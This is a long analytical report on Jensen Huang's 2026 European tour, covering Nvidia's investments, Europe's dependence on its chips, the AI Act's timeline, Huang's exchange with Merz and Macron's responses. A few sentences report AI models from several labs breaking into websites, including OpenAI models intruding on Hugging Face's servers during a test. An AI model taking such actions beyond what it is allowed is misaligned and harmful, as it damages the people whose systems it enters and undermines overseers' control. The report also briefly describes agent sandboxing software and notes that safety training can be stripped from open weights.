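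Europe has its own chip designers. Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France work on chips for inference, and France's SiPearl designs general-purpose processors for supercomputers. None of them can replace the thousands of linked GPUs that trained Large 4. They also rely on foreign factories, mainly in Taiwan, and on American design software, which may give Washington a claim over some of their products. A European company that only wants to run an open model in 2026 can therefore do so without Nvidia, but it will find it very hard to avoid American technology entirely.

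### Whether the spending deepens dependence

Basu concludes that countries seeking independence in AI may end up more reliant than ever on one American company. FrenchWeb similarly describes European ambitions for sovereignty meeting an American offer.

France's public projects give this argument some support. LINAGORA, a French software company, trained its Luciole models on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer, and distributes them through Hugging Face, according to TechDefused. Jean Zay's newest GPUs are Nvidia's, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. In June, France's public AI factory began a programme with Nvidia to give start-ups easier access to computing power and AI services, according to GENCI's *AI Factory France × NVIDIA Program Launches at VivaTech* (2026). Start-ups that learn to work with Nvidia's tools at public expense will probably keep using them when they can pay.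 Nvidia describes French models and platforms as designed around local languages and European requirements, which may well be true but does not reduce the dependence on its chips.

How much more a company relies on Nvidia after switching depends on what it used before. A company that replaces ChatGPT with an open model on its own GPUs was already relying on Nvidia indirectly, because OpenAI is one of the largest users of Nvidia's chips. It now relies on one American supplier instead of at least two. A customer of Anthropic might become more dependent on Nvidia, because Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

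Basu's warning applies best to governments. A company buys GPUs to get a job done, but a government that pays extra for sovereignty wants to be able to refuse a foreign supplier, which is harder if all its software works with only one make of chip. A ministry that orders 10,000 Nvidia GPUs could require its contractors to show once a year that the same model runs acceptably on a small AMD cluster. The test would cost money and slow some projects, and the ministry would still depend on American companies. But it would know how long a switch would take, and Nvidia would have to allow for that when it set its next price.

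## Regulation and risk: speed up or slow down

Huang used the tour to argue that Europe should hurry. In London on 16 October he said nothing pained him more than seeing Germany, once a leader in technology, left so far behind, according to 孔尔军's *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He suggested that Europeans might be overcomplicating things and should just get started. By then, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the heads of several of Nvidia's largest customers had asked for a slower pace.

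### Huang on the dangers of AI

Huang called for "responsible optimism" at a press conference ending his visit to Berlin on 22 October, according to AFP's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026). He said that claims about AI ending human civilisation were made up and spread because they make headlines, and that business and political leaders should describe a hopeful future instead. He also said that anyone who knows they are causing harm must stop at once, but that nobody should try to stifle AI.

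"Made up" is too strong. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. These answers are guesses, and researchers have no special skill at forecasting. But many people who worry about the danger build AI for a living and gain little from frightening their customers.

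His rule about stopping at once is sensible, but it only works if someone notices the harm in time. That includes intrusions like the series of incidents AFP mentions, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into dozens of websites.

Nvidia opposes strict regulation of AI systems and recommends its own product for confining AI agents that misbehave. Software of this kind runs an agent inside a closed environment and checks each attempt to open a file or contact another computer against a list of permissions. This could prevent many accidents at companies that install it, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without restrictions. AFP notes that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned in September about this kind of misuse, including engineered viruses and attacks on power grids.

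Rochefort (2026), in *À contre-courant, Jensen Huang balaie toutes les craintes sur l’IA*, asked whether Nvidia could afford to take any other view. It probably could not, since a slowdown would reduce its orders. That is a good reason to check Huang's claims carefully, but it does not make them false, and the people calling for a slowdown have commercial interests too.

### The exchange with Merz

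Huang made his best-known remark on regulation on 19 October, at the investment summit in Berlin, when Merz asked him for advice. According to 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, Merz said that Brussels was having a heated debate about AI rules and often compared Europe's approach with America's. He assumed that he and Huang both rejected the extremes of no regulation and too much. He said that Europe had to consider the damage AI might do, and that some had already happened. He asked how best to regulate AI and how Europe could do it better than other countries.

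Huang replied that safety was essential, because an industry with unsafe products has no future. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which have to be capable and safe before anyone will buy them. He said companies must first invent the technology that makes AI safe, then adopt good working practices, and that the industry and governments should regulate only after that. He said the rules should cover particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

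He added that Germany should want its AI industry to be successful and responsible. "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," Basu quotes him as saying. Merz answered that Europe needed at least Europe-wide rules, or even worldwide ones. Huang interrupted him: "Give Germany a chance. Give this industry a chance."

Huang said nobody can regulate technology that doesn't exist, and the longer transcript shows that he was talking about safety technology. He meant that a government cannot usefully require a safeguard before someone has invented it. The headline of 孔尔军's report turned the exchange into a taunt that Europe has no AI technology to regulate.

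Even this milder claim has exceptions, because a demanding rule can give companies a reason to invent the safeguard. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years, although the carmakers had no device that could do it. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

Huang had already argued for regulating how AI is used. In September, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, he said lawmakers should regulate products and should not treat AI like social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Regulating products works well for a medical assistant, because a health regulator knows what a dangerous mistake looks like in a hospital, but less well when thousands of products use the same model and inherit the same flaw. Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem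 by certifying engines separately from the aircraft that use them.

A law that covers only finished products can also apply too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, when such a law might not have applied.

The remark about a thriving industry is the weakest part of his answer, because Europe would have plenty of AI to regulate even if it had no AI companies. Europeans use American and Chinese models every day, and EU law applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

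Merz's reply was also friendlier to business than the interruption made it sound, because without common European rules, a start-up in Munich might have to satisfy a different law in each of the EU's 27 countries.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces the next model. Suppose outside experts need two months to test a new model. If a new generation arrives every year, the tests take up a sixth of the time between models. If automated research shortens that time to three months, the tests take up two thirds of it, and companies will be tempted to skip some.

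Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Hassabis's support is particularly relevant to Europe because Google DeepMind is based in London.

Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, after Huang's tour. He opposed a general pause but proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, evaluators working inside their labs, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

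Some European campaigners want stricter limits on AI. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. The French Center for AI Safety helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

China is the hardest problem for anyone proposing a slowdown. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a good part of the American lead unless China waited too. That is why the employees' letter asked for an international effort. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection to Amodei's plan. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic can afford expensive tests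 more easily than a new company can, but a law could avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest models.

Huang is right to insist that delay also does harm. If AI can find a useful drug a year sooner, a year's delay will harm patients. He also argues that capability and safety have to advance together. This is often true of cars, since better sensors help a car both to drive and to avoid a crash. It is less true of hacking, where a model that gets better at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

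Huang and Amodei disagree less about Europe than their slogans suggest. Amodei's waiting period would apply to a few companies building the strongest models, so a German machine-builder could still adopt existing models as fast as Huang wants. They disagree mainly about whether governments should regulate the models themselves, which Amodei wants and Huang opposes.

### Whether Europe would make the race more dangerous

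*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to skip. The team with the highest total of skill and skipped safety work wins, but the more safety work it skipped, the more likely a disaster becomes.

Suppose the leading team has a skill of 5.0, the second has 4.8, and a team can gain at most 1.0 by skipping all its safety work. The second team can catch up by skipping a fifth of its safety work, which puts pressure on the leader to skip some too. A European team with a skill of 3.0 could reach only 4.0 by skipping all of its safety work, so neither of the top two teams would need to respond. If the European team's skill rose to 4.9, it would become the leader's closest rival and make the race more dangerous.

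Europe was much closer to the first case in October 2026. Mistral was still well behind Anthropic. Spending on a hospital assistant or a planning tool mostly spreads existing technology and puts little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to cut corners.

European spending could still speed up the leaders indirectly by helping Nvidia pay for the development of faster chips. In the short run it could slow them down, because when supplies are tight, GPUs that go to Munich are unavailable to American laboratories. Both effects are probably small while Europe has so little of the world's computing capacity.

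Publishing a model's weights carries a separate risk, because users can then remove its safety training with a little further training. Large 4 probably added little to this risk, because Chinese open models with similar or better security skills were already available. The risk would be greater if Mistral built its gigawatt of computing power, overtook the closed American models and still published the weights. Europe would then be fully in the race Huang described, and the case for testing its models before release would be as strong as the case for testing Anthropic's.

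### What the AI Act required in October 2026

The EU's main AI law is the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

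| Duties | Original start | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models, and risk tests for the most powerful | August 2025 | In force; the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | In force, with extra time for some existing systems |
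| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exams | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The EU had postponed its high-risk rules, which regulate particular uses and products and were the part of the law closest to what Huang recommended. The duties for general-purpose models, which apply to the underlying technology, were already in force.

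The strictest of those duties probably apply to Mistral. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A rough estimate for Large 4 multiplies the GPUs' total running time by the speed at which they actually worked:

training calculations = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Mistral used nearly 6 million GPU-hours. A Grace Blackwell GPU can do about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and large training runs often achieve about a third of that peak. At that rate, Mistral's GPU-hours would amount to about 1.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly twice the threshold. At that level, Mistral would have to test the model for serious risks, try to reduce them and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model above the threshold from these duties.

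These duties did not stop Mistral from training or publishing Large 4, though they may have added some cost. The AI Act constrained Doctolib even less in October. If its clinical assistants count as high-risk medical devices, the Act's main requirements for them will not apply until August 2028, although Europe's existing rules on medical devices and privacy already do.

### Rules, money, energy and market size

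The AI Act came too late to explain why Europe fell behind. When it came into force, the United States already had most of the world's largest technology companies and a long lead in AI investment. A better candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Economists have had time to measure its effects.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found in 2022 that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, led about a third of them to disappear, while the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared were probably little used, but some of those that developers never launched might have succeeded. In 2024, Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and found that two years after the law took effect, the European companies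 stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. Huang is right that European rules can hold back technology companies, even if the added privacy was worth it.

The AI Act may have a similar effect on small companies once the high-risk rules start. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The upper figure is nearly 7% of the funds of a start-up that has raised €5 million, but only about 0.01% of Mistral's €3 billion. Complaints about the rules come from European companies as well as American suppliers. In July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders, including the heads of ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

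European rules cannot explain the differences in AI use within Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 42% of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5% in Romania. Both countries are subject to the GDPR and the AI Act. Denmark has richer companies and more workers with digital skills, which probably explains much more of the gap than EU law could.

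Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law, but it still attracted far less AI investment than the United States in 2024. Stanford HAI counted $4.5 billion of private investment in British AI companies that year and $109 billion in American ones, which is roughly five times as much per person. Sweden, which is in the EU, attracted $4.3 billion with less than a sixth of Britain's population, though one or two big deals can distort the figure for a small country.

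Lack of investment is a stronger explanation for Europe's shortage of leading AI developers, because a company that needs billions for its next training run will go where investors can provide them. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that venture capital funds in the EU raised only 5% of the world total, compared with 52% for US funds. It also found that 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

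The size of the market affects how willing those investors are to invest. The EU has about 450 million people, but a company selling hospital software has to deal with languages, health systems and purchasing rules that differ between countries. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. Economists dispute these figures because the method also counts people's preference for local products as a barrier, but even half the estimate for services would seriously handicap a software company.

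In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford blamed Europe's lag mainly on its divided market, weak capital markets, harsh treatment of failed businesses and difficulty attracting foreign talent. She considered digital regulation much less important.

Some of her causes are also matters of law. Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste, two French economic writers, estimated that restructuring costs a large company about seven months' salary per job cut in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France. If a company hires 100 people for an AI project with an 80% chance of failing, the expected cost of closing it is 80% × 100 × 7 = 560 months of salary in the United States and 3,040 in France. A French company therefore has a good reason to choose a safer project, even without any AI rules.

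Energy is the biggest constraint on data centres, mainly because of long waits for grid connections. *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (McHugh, 2026) lists problems for German industry as a whole: high energy prices, Chinese competition and red tape that can delay projects for years. The red tape supports Huang's general complaint about European regulation, but loosening the AI Act would not make building permits easier to get.

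No study has measured all these causes together, so any ranking is partly a judgement. A shortage of capital is probably the biggest obstacle to training the strongest models. Power supply is probably the biggest obstacle for data centres, while ordinary companies are more likely to be held back by a lack of skills and a divided market. The AI Act has been a much smaller obstacle so far, though its costs for small companies could rise from December 2027. Merz would probably bring more AI to Germany by making it easier to build data centres and sell software across Europe than by weakening the rules for powerful models.

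### Nvidia's offer to British safety researchers

Nvidia's largest contribution to AI safety on the tour went to Britain. On 14 October it promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for research into the safety and security of AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). Researchers would use machines in Britain owned by Nvidia's cloud partners, but would need other funding for salaries.

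Most of the computing time is meant for safety researchers across Britain. A smaller share would go to BOLD at the University of Oxford, SOFAIR at University College London, and Imperial College London, which would work on safety engineering and robotics.

The offer is worth $50 million a year. At the illustrative price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would buy 10 million hours, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs all year, almost exactly the size of Sweden's Sferical One. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, though they are older and slower. A university group that usually works with a few dozen GPUs could run much larger experiments, such as testing how hundreds of agents behave together.

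The gift is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Nvidia may pay its partners less than the full market price, and because those partners run Nvidia chips, some of the money could return to the company as orders. Five days earlier, Nvidia had promised four times as much to American science. Dina also notes that AMD, Nvidia's rival, had pledged up to £2 billion to Britain in June, although that included stakes in start-ups.

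Nvidia had not signed any contracts when it announced the offer. It still had to choose the cloud companies, design the system and agree commercial terms. British ministers welcomed the offer anyway, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it a vote of confidence in British research.

The planned work covers secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats, all useful subjects. But it would use Nvidia's OpenShell software, in which agents run, and its Sentry reference design. Researchers could end up improving products that Nvidia sells as an alternative to regulation. The contracts should therefore guarantee researchers the right to publish any flaws they find in Nvidia's software and to spend some of the computing time on systems that Nvidia did not make.

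## How European leaders responded

Macron responded to Huang on the evening of the Paris event by welcoming Nvidia as a partner. Seven weeks later, after Huang had resigned and returned, Macron warned that Europe relied too heavily on Nvidia's chips.

### Macron's welcome

Macron wrote on X that Nvidia was investing in French companies and had committed to supporting "our Franco-German initiative" for open research in Europe, according to the AFP report in Lecourrier.vn. He said this was all the more valuable because France and Nvidia both wanted AI that was open and safe and that served "our sovereignty".

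The Franco-German initiative is the vaguest part of Macron's post. In the sentences AFP quoted, he did not say who would run it, who would pay for it or what Nvidia had promised. AFP's summary of Nvidia's post that evening mentions investment, open source and AI safety but not the initiative. The promised support could mean a few engineers or thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's gift to British researchers the next day was much more specific, with a value, a term and three named universities.

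France and Germany already work together on AI. Their research institutes Inria and DFKI signed a cooperation agreement in 2020. In November 2025 Macron and Merz held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where the two governments set up a joint task force and planned to bring AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP into public administration. Macron did not link Nvidia to any of these projects in his quoted remarks.

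Computing time would probably be Nvidia's most useful contribution, because scientists can't properly check a published result without enough GPUs to repeat the work. Repeating a training run that used 500 GPUs for 30 days takes 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.8 million at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. Few university groups could pay that from an ordinary grant.

France's economy minister was also enthusiastic, comparing the AI revolution to the Gold Rush, Basu reports. The comparison supports Huang's advice to hurry, since the first miners to arrive took the best claims. It is less flattering to France, because it puts the country in the position of the miners, many of whom went home with little. Nvidia is in the position of the merchants who sold them tools and supplies, some of whom grew rich.

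Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026), published the next morning, put Nvidia's European investments at almost $10 billion and linked them to France's push for sovereignty. That total evidently included the $2 billion Huang had promised the evening before.

### What Macron had said before

Macron had heard Huang's complaint about Europe at least once before. In June 2025 he gave a dinner at the Élysée to celebrate Nvidia's deal with Mistral. Huang interrupted the celebrations to tell the guests that the problem in Europe and France was "You are too slow", and compared this to the French approach to wine. Eléonore Crespo, who was at the dinner, told the story in Bloomberg Tax's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Becoming Tech ‘Colony’* (2025). She co-founded Pigment, one of the four French companies that Huang chose for investment sixteen months later.

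Macron had earlier called the partnership between Mistral and the American company Nvidia "historic" and urged other French companies to join it, according to AFP.

By June 2026 Macron was putting more emphasis on European suppliers. In a speech marking ten years of VivaTech, he called for support for open source and asked Europeans to "prefer European tech" (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). He warned that they would otherwise become consumers of technology made by others. Europeans had just lost access to Anthropic's Fable model under the American export order.

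His welcome in October is only partly consistent with this speech. Nvidia was supporting open research and French companies, as he wanted, but it is not a European technology company.

### Britain, Sweden and Germany

Britain's AI minister praised Nvidia's gift of computing time, but that praise does not imply agreement with Huang's view that Britain always finds a reason not to build.

The British government had gone further during an earlier visit by Huang. In June 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, appeared with him at London Tech Week and announced £1 billion to expand the country's public computing power twentyfold. Huang's presence brought the announcement more attention, but even this pledge is weak evidence of his influence, because the government had already adopted the twentyfold target in January 2025.

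In Sweden, the largest commitment came from business. The owners of Sferical One had announced the supercomputer with Nvidia in May 2025, and Huang's October 2026 visit marked the project's completion.

The German government's response was more substantial. Merz asked Huang for advice and then defended common European rules. During the visit, EconoTimes reported that German ministries had signed a declaration with Nvidia on developing AI models for industry. The declaration gave officials and the company a shared aim, but such documents normally record intentions, and a ministry still needs a budget and a contract before it can buy anything.

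At the Berlin summit in November 2025, Merz's government had already joined France in asking for a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. By the time Huang asked Merz to give the industry a chance, the EU had granted a longer delay.

### Brussels, founders and protesters

The European Commission had accepted much of Huang's argument before he made it in Paris. Its plan for gigafactories dates from February 2025. In October 2025 it published its Apply AI strategy, which set aside about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI in fields such as health care, energy and manufacturing. These policies address computing power and everyday use of AI, two of the three things Huang's "race" could mean.

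The European Parliament's position is closer to Macron's. In January 2026 it passed a non-binding resolution calling on the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign digital technology. The resolution covered cloud services and software as well as chips.

Many European technology companies had asked for something stronger. In March 2025 a group of them, under the name EuroStack, wrote to the Commission asking that public buyers favour European suppliers. Such a rule would help Mistral or a European cloud company but do little to reduce purchases from Nvidia, because no European manufacturer makes a comparable GPU. A strict version could exclude a European data centre for using American chips.

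These policies and appeals are general statements about AI, not responses to Huang's October call. The founders who took Nvidia's money did respond to it. Doctolib's chief executive welcomed the investment and, AFP reports, called his company's assistants for doctors and nurses a major priority for 2027 and 2028. He had good reason to sound pleased because Nvidia had just invested in his company, so his view is weak evidence about companies that Nvidia passed over.

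The protesters who interrupted Huang's Berlin speech were also responding directly to him. The French human rights league's campaign over Doctolib's medical data began before anyone knew about Nvidia's investment, so it was not a response to him.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. At a congressional hearing in early December, he denied knowingly passing on confidential information, according to Trend's *Macron warnt vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026).

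News of Huang's departure from Nvidia broke while much of the European technology industry was at the Web Summit in Lisbon. Euronews' *Démission de Jensen Huang chez Nvidia* (2026) quoted two economists there. One called the departure a "critical error" and a significant loss for the industry, while the other argued that large companies are built to outlast the people who run them.

The French start-ups' immediate question was whether Nvidia would still pay. Huang had presented the investments as personal gestures, but Nvidia was the investor. Colette Kress, its finance chief, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. She presumably knew about the investments, which made a sudden change less likely.

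Roxanne Varza of Station F said that founders had mixed reactions but showed little fear of losing Nvidia's support, according to EconoTimes. She thought the main risk was damage to the company's reputation. Two of the four French companies were based at Station F and a third was a partner, so she was well placed to hear of a problem. But she also had an interest in reassuring people, and said only that "to our knowledge" Nvidia had not withdrawn anything. She gave no amounts or payment dates.

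Some founders wondered whether the upheaval might create openings for European competitors. Varza thought a few would probably try, but she knew of no new projects after one day. She also pointed out that Europe had been discussing its dependence on Nvidia for years. Founders also took the upheaval as a lesson not to tie a company too closely to one person.

Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned. A chip designer would have needed years to develop a competing product, so his absence changed little for anyone hoping to replace Nvidia. But it did draw attention to how a boardroom decision in California could unsettle companies in Paris.

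### Macron's December interview

Macron discussed Huang's return in an interview that Politico published on 1 December. Cattafesta (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron veut réduire la dépendance européenne aux puces de Nvidia* that Macron saw no risk to France's security but was waiting for clarification from the American authorities. Macron declined to comment on the scandal itself and praised Huang's success in business, calling his approach "very impressive".

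President Trump had already vouched for Huang, saying that he was no threat and was essential to the world economy, according to an AFP report of 27 November published by Blick, *Trump assure que le patron de Nvidia n'est pas une menace* (2026). Macron evidently wanted more than that. His caution was reasonable, since a supplier learns details of its customers' plans, such as how many chips they want and where they will install them. France would have reason to worry if such details about a military data centre had leaked, even if every chip worked perfectly.

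Macron was more critical of Europe's dependence than of Huang. He said that anyone building data centres today needs Nvidia and that Europe was "very, very" dependent on it, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026). He said Europe was beginning to diversify because other companies supplied comparable equipment. He called his strategy "de-risking", which means keeping a supplier while making sure losing it would not be a disaster.

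Macron also said that when an AI agent causes harm, legal responsibility should fall on AI companies rather than individual executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat* (2026). EU law was about to move in the same direction. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or damage from a defective AI system can then claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

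Two days after the interview appeared, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron had called for more public and private money for AI, to keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models. His remarks were about AI in general. His call for investment resembles Huang's, but he had been making similar appeals long before the tour.

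### Whether Macron contradicted himself

Macron's October and December statements are compatible. In October he welcomed Nvidia's money and support for research, and in December he wanted Europe to have other chip suppliers as well. He had already urged Europeans in June to prefer their own technology, so the scandal did not change his mind.

His emphasis changed, though. In October he presented Nvidia's involvement as serving French sovereignty, and in December he described reliance on the company as a risk to reduce. Both can be true. Doctolib, for example, would own its models but run them on Nvidia's chips.

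Europe could buy more from Nvidia and still become less dependent on it. Suppose Nvidia's chips provide 95 of every 100 units of AI computing power in Europe. If Europe adds another 100 units and buys 70 of them from Nvidia, Nvidia's share falls from 95% to about 83% (165 of 200).

A bigger reduction would be much harder. If Europe doubled its computing power and wanted to cut Nvidia's share to half, it could buy only 5 of the next 100 units from Nvidia. If capacity instead grew tenfold, as Huang promised in 2025, Nvidia could supply 405 of the 900 new units, or 45%. Fast growth makes diversification easier because the chips already installed become a smaller share of the total. Macron and Huang can both want more data centres, but they will disagree about who should supply them.

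The planned 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju will be an important test. It could hold about 600,000 GPUs, on the same power assumptions as for Sweden's Sferical One. Nvidia is one of its backers and will presumably expect to supply most of the chips. If it supplies them, Europe would need very large orders for other makers' chips to offset them. Much of the decision about chips will fall to Macron's successor, since Macron's term ends in May 2027 and the campus is due to open in 2028.

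The Franco-German initiative raises the same question on a smaller scale. If Nvidia contributes GPUs, France and Germany could still require its researchers to publish programs that also run on AMD's chips.

### Budgets, purchases and laws

Most of the public measures that match Huang's advice came before his tour, so his October 2026 remarks cannot have caused them.

| Measure | Date | Relation to the tour |
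|---|---|---|
| EU plan for a €20 billion gigafactory fund | February 2025 | 20 months earlier |
| £1 billion for public computing power in Britain | June 2025 | 16 months earlier, announced alongside Huang |
| EU's Apply AI strategy | October 2025 | A year earlier |
| Contract for France's Alice Recoque supercomputer, with AMD chips | November 2025 | 11 months earlier |
| Postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules | Proposed November 2025, in force July 2026 | Nearly 3 months earlier |
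| German ministries' declaration with Nvidia | October 2026 | During the tour |

The German declaration is the response most likely to have resulted from Huang's tour, although officials had probably negotiated it before he arrived. The contract for Alice Recoque supports Macron's claim that Europe has begun to diversify.

Early December is too soon to judge whether the tour led to public orders for chips. In an ordinary open tender, EU rules normally give suppliers at least 30 days to bid, and the buyer must wait at least ten more days after choosing a winner before signing the contract. If a ministry had published a tender the day after Huang's Berlin speech and picked a winner as soon as bidding closed, it could not have signed before 1 December, and comparing bids for a large computer usually takes months.

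Budgets are also slow to change. The French government must present its draft budget for the next year by the first Tuesday in October, which in 2026 was a week before Huang spoke in Paris. Parliament can still amend the draft, but a large new programme would more naturally go in the following year's budget. At EU level, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems took about eight months, which was quick by EU standards.

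The tour's first cost to the public may be the salaries of British researchers who use the computing time Nvidia donated. If 100 people worked on the machines full time, at a total cost of £100,000 each, they would cost £10 million a year, and public research grants would probably cover much of that.
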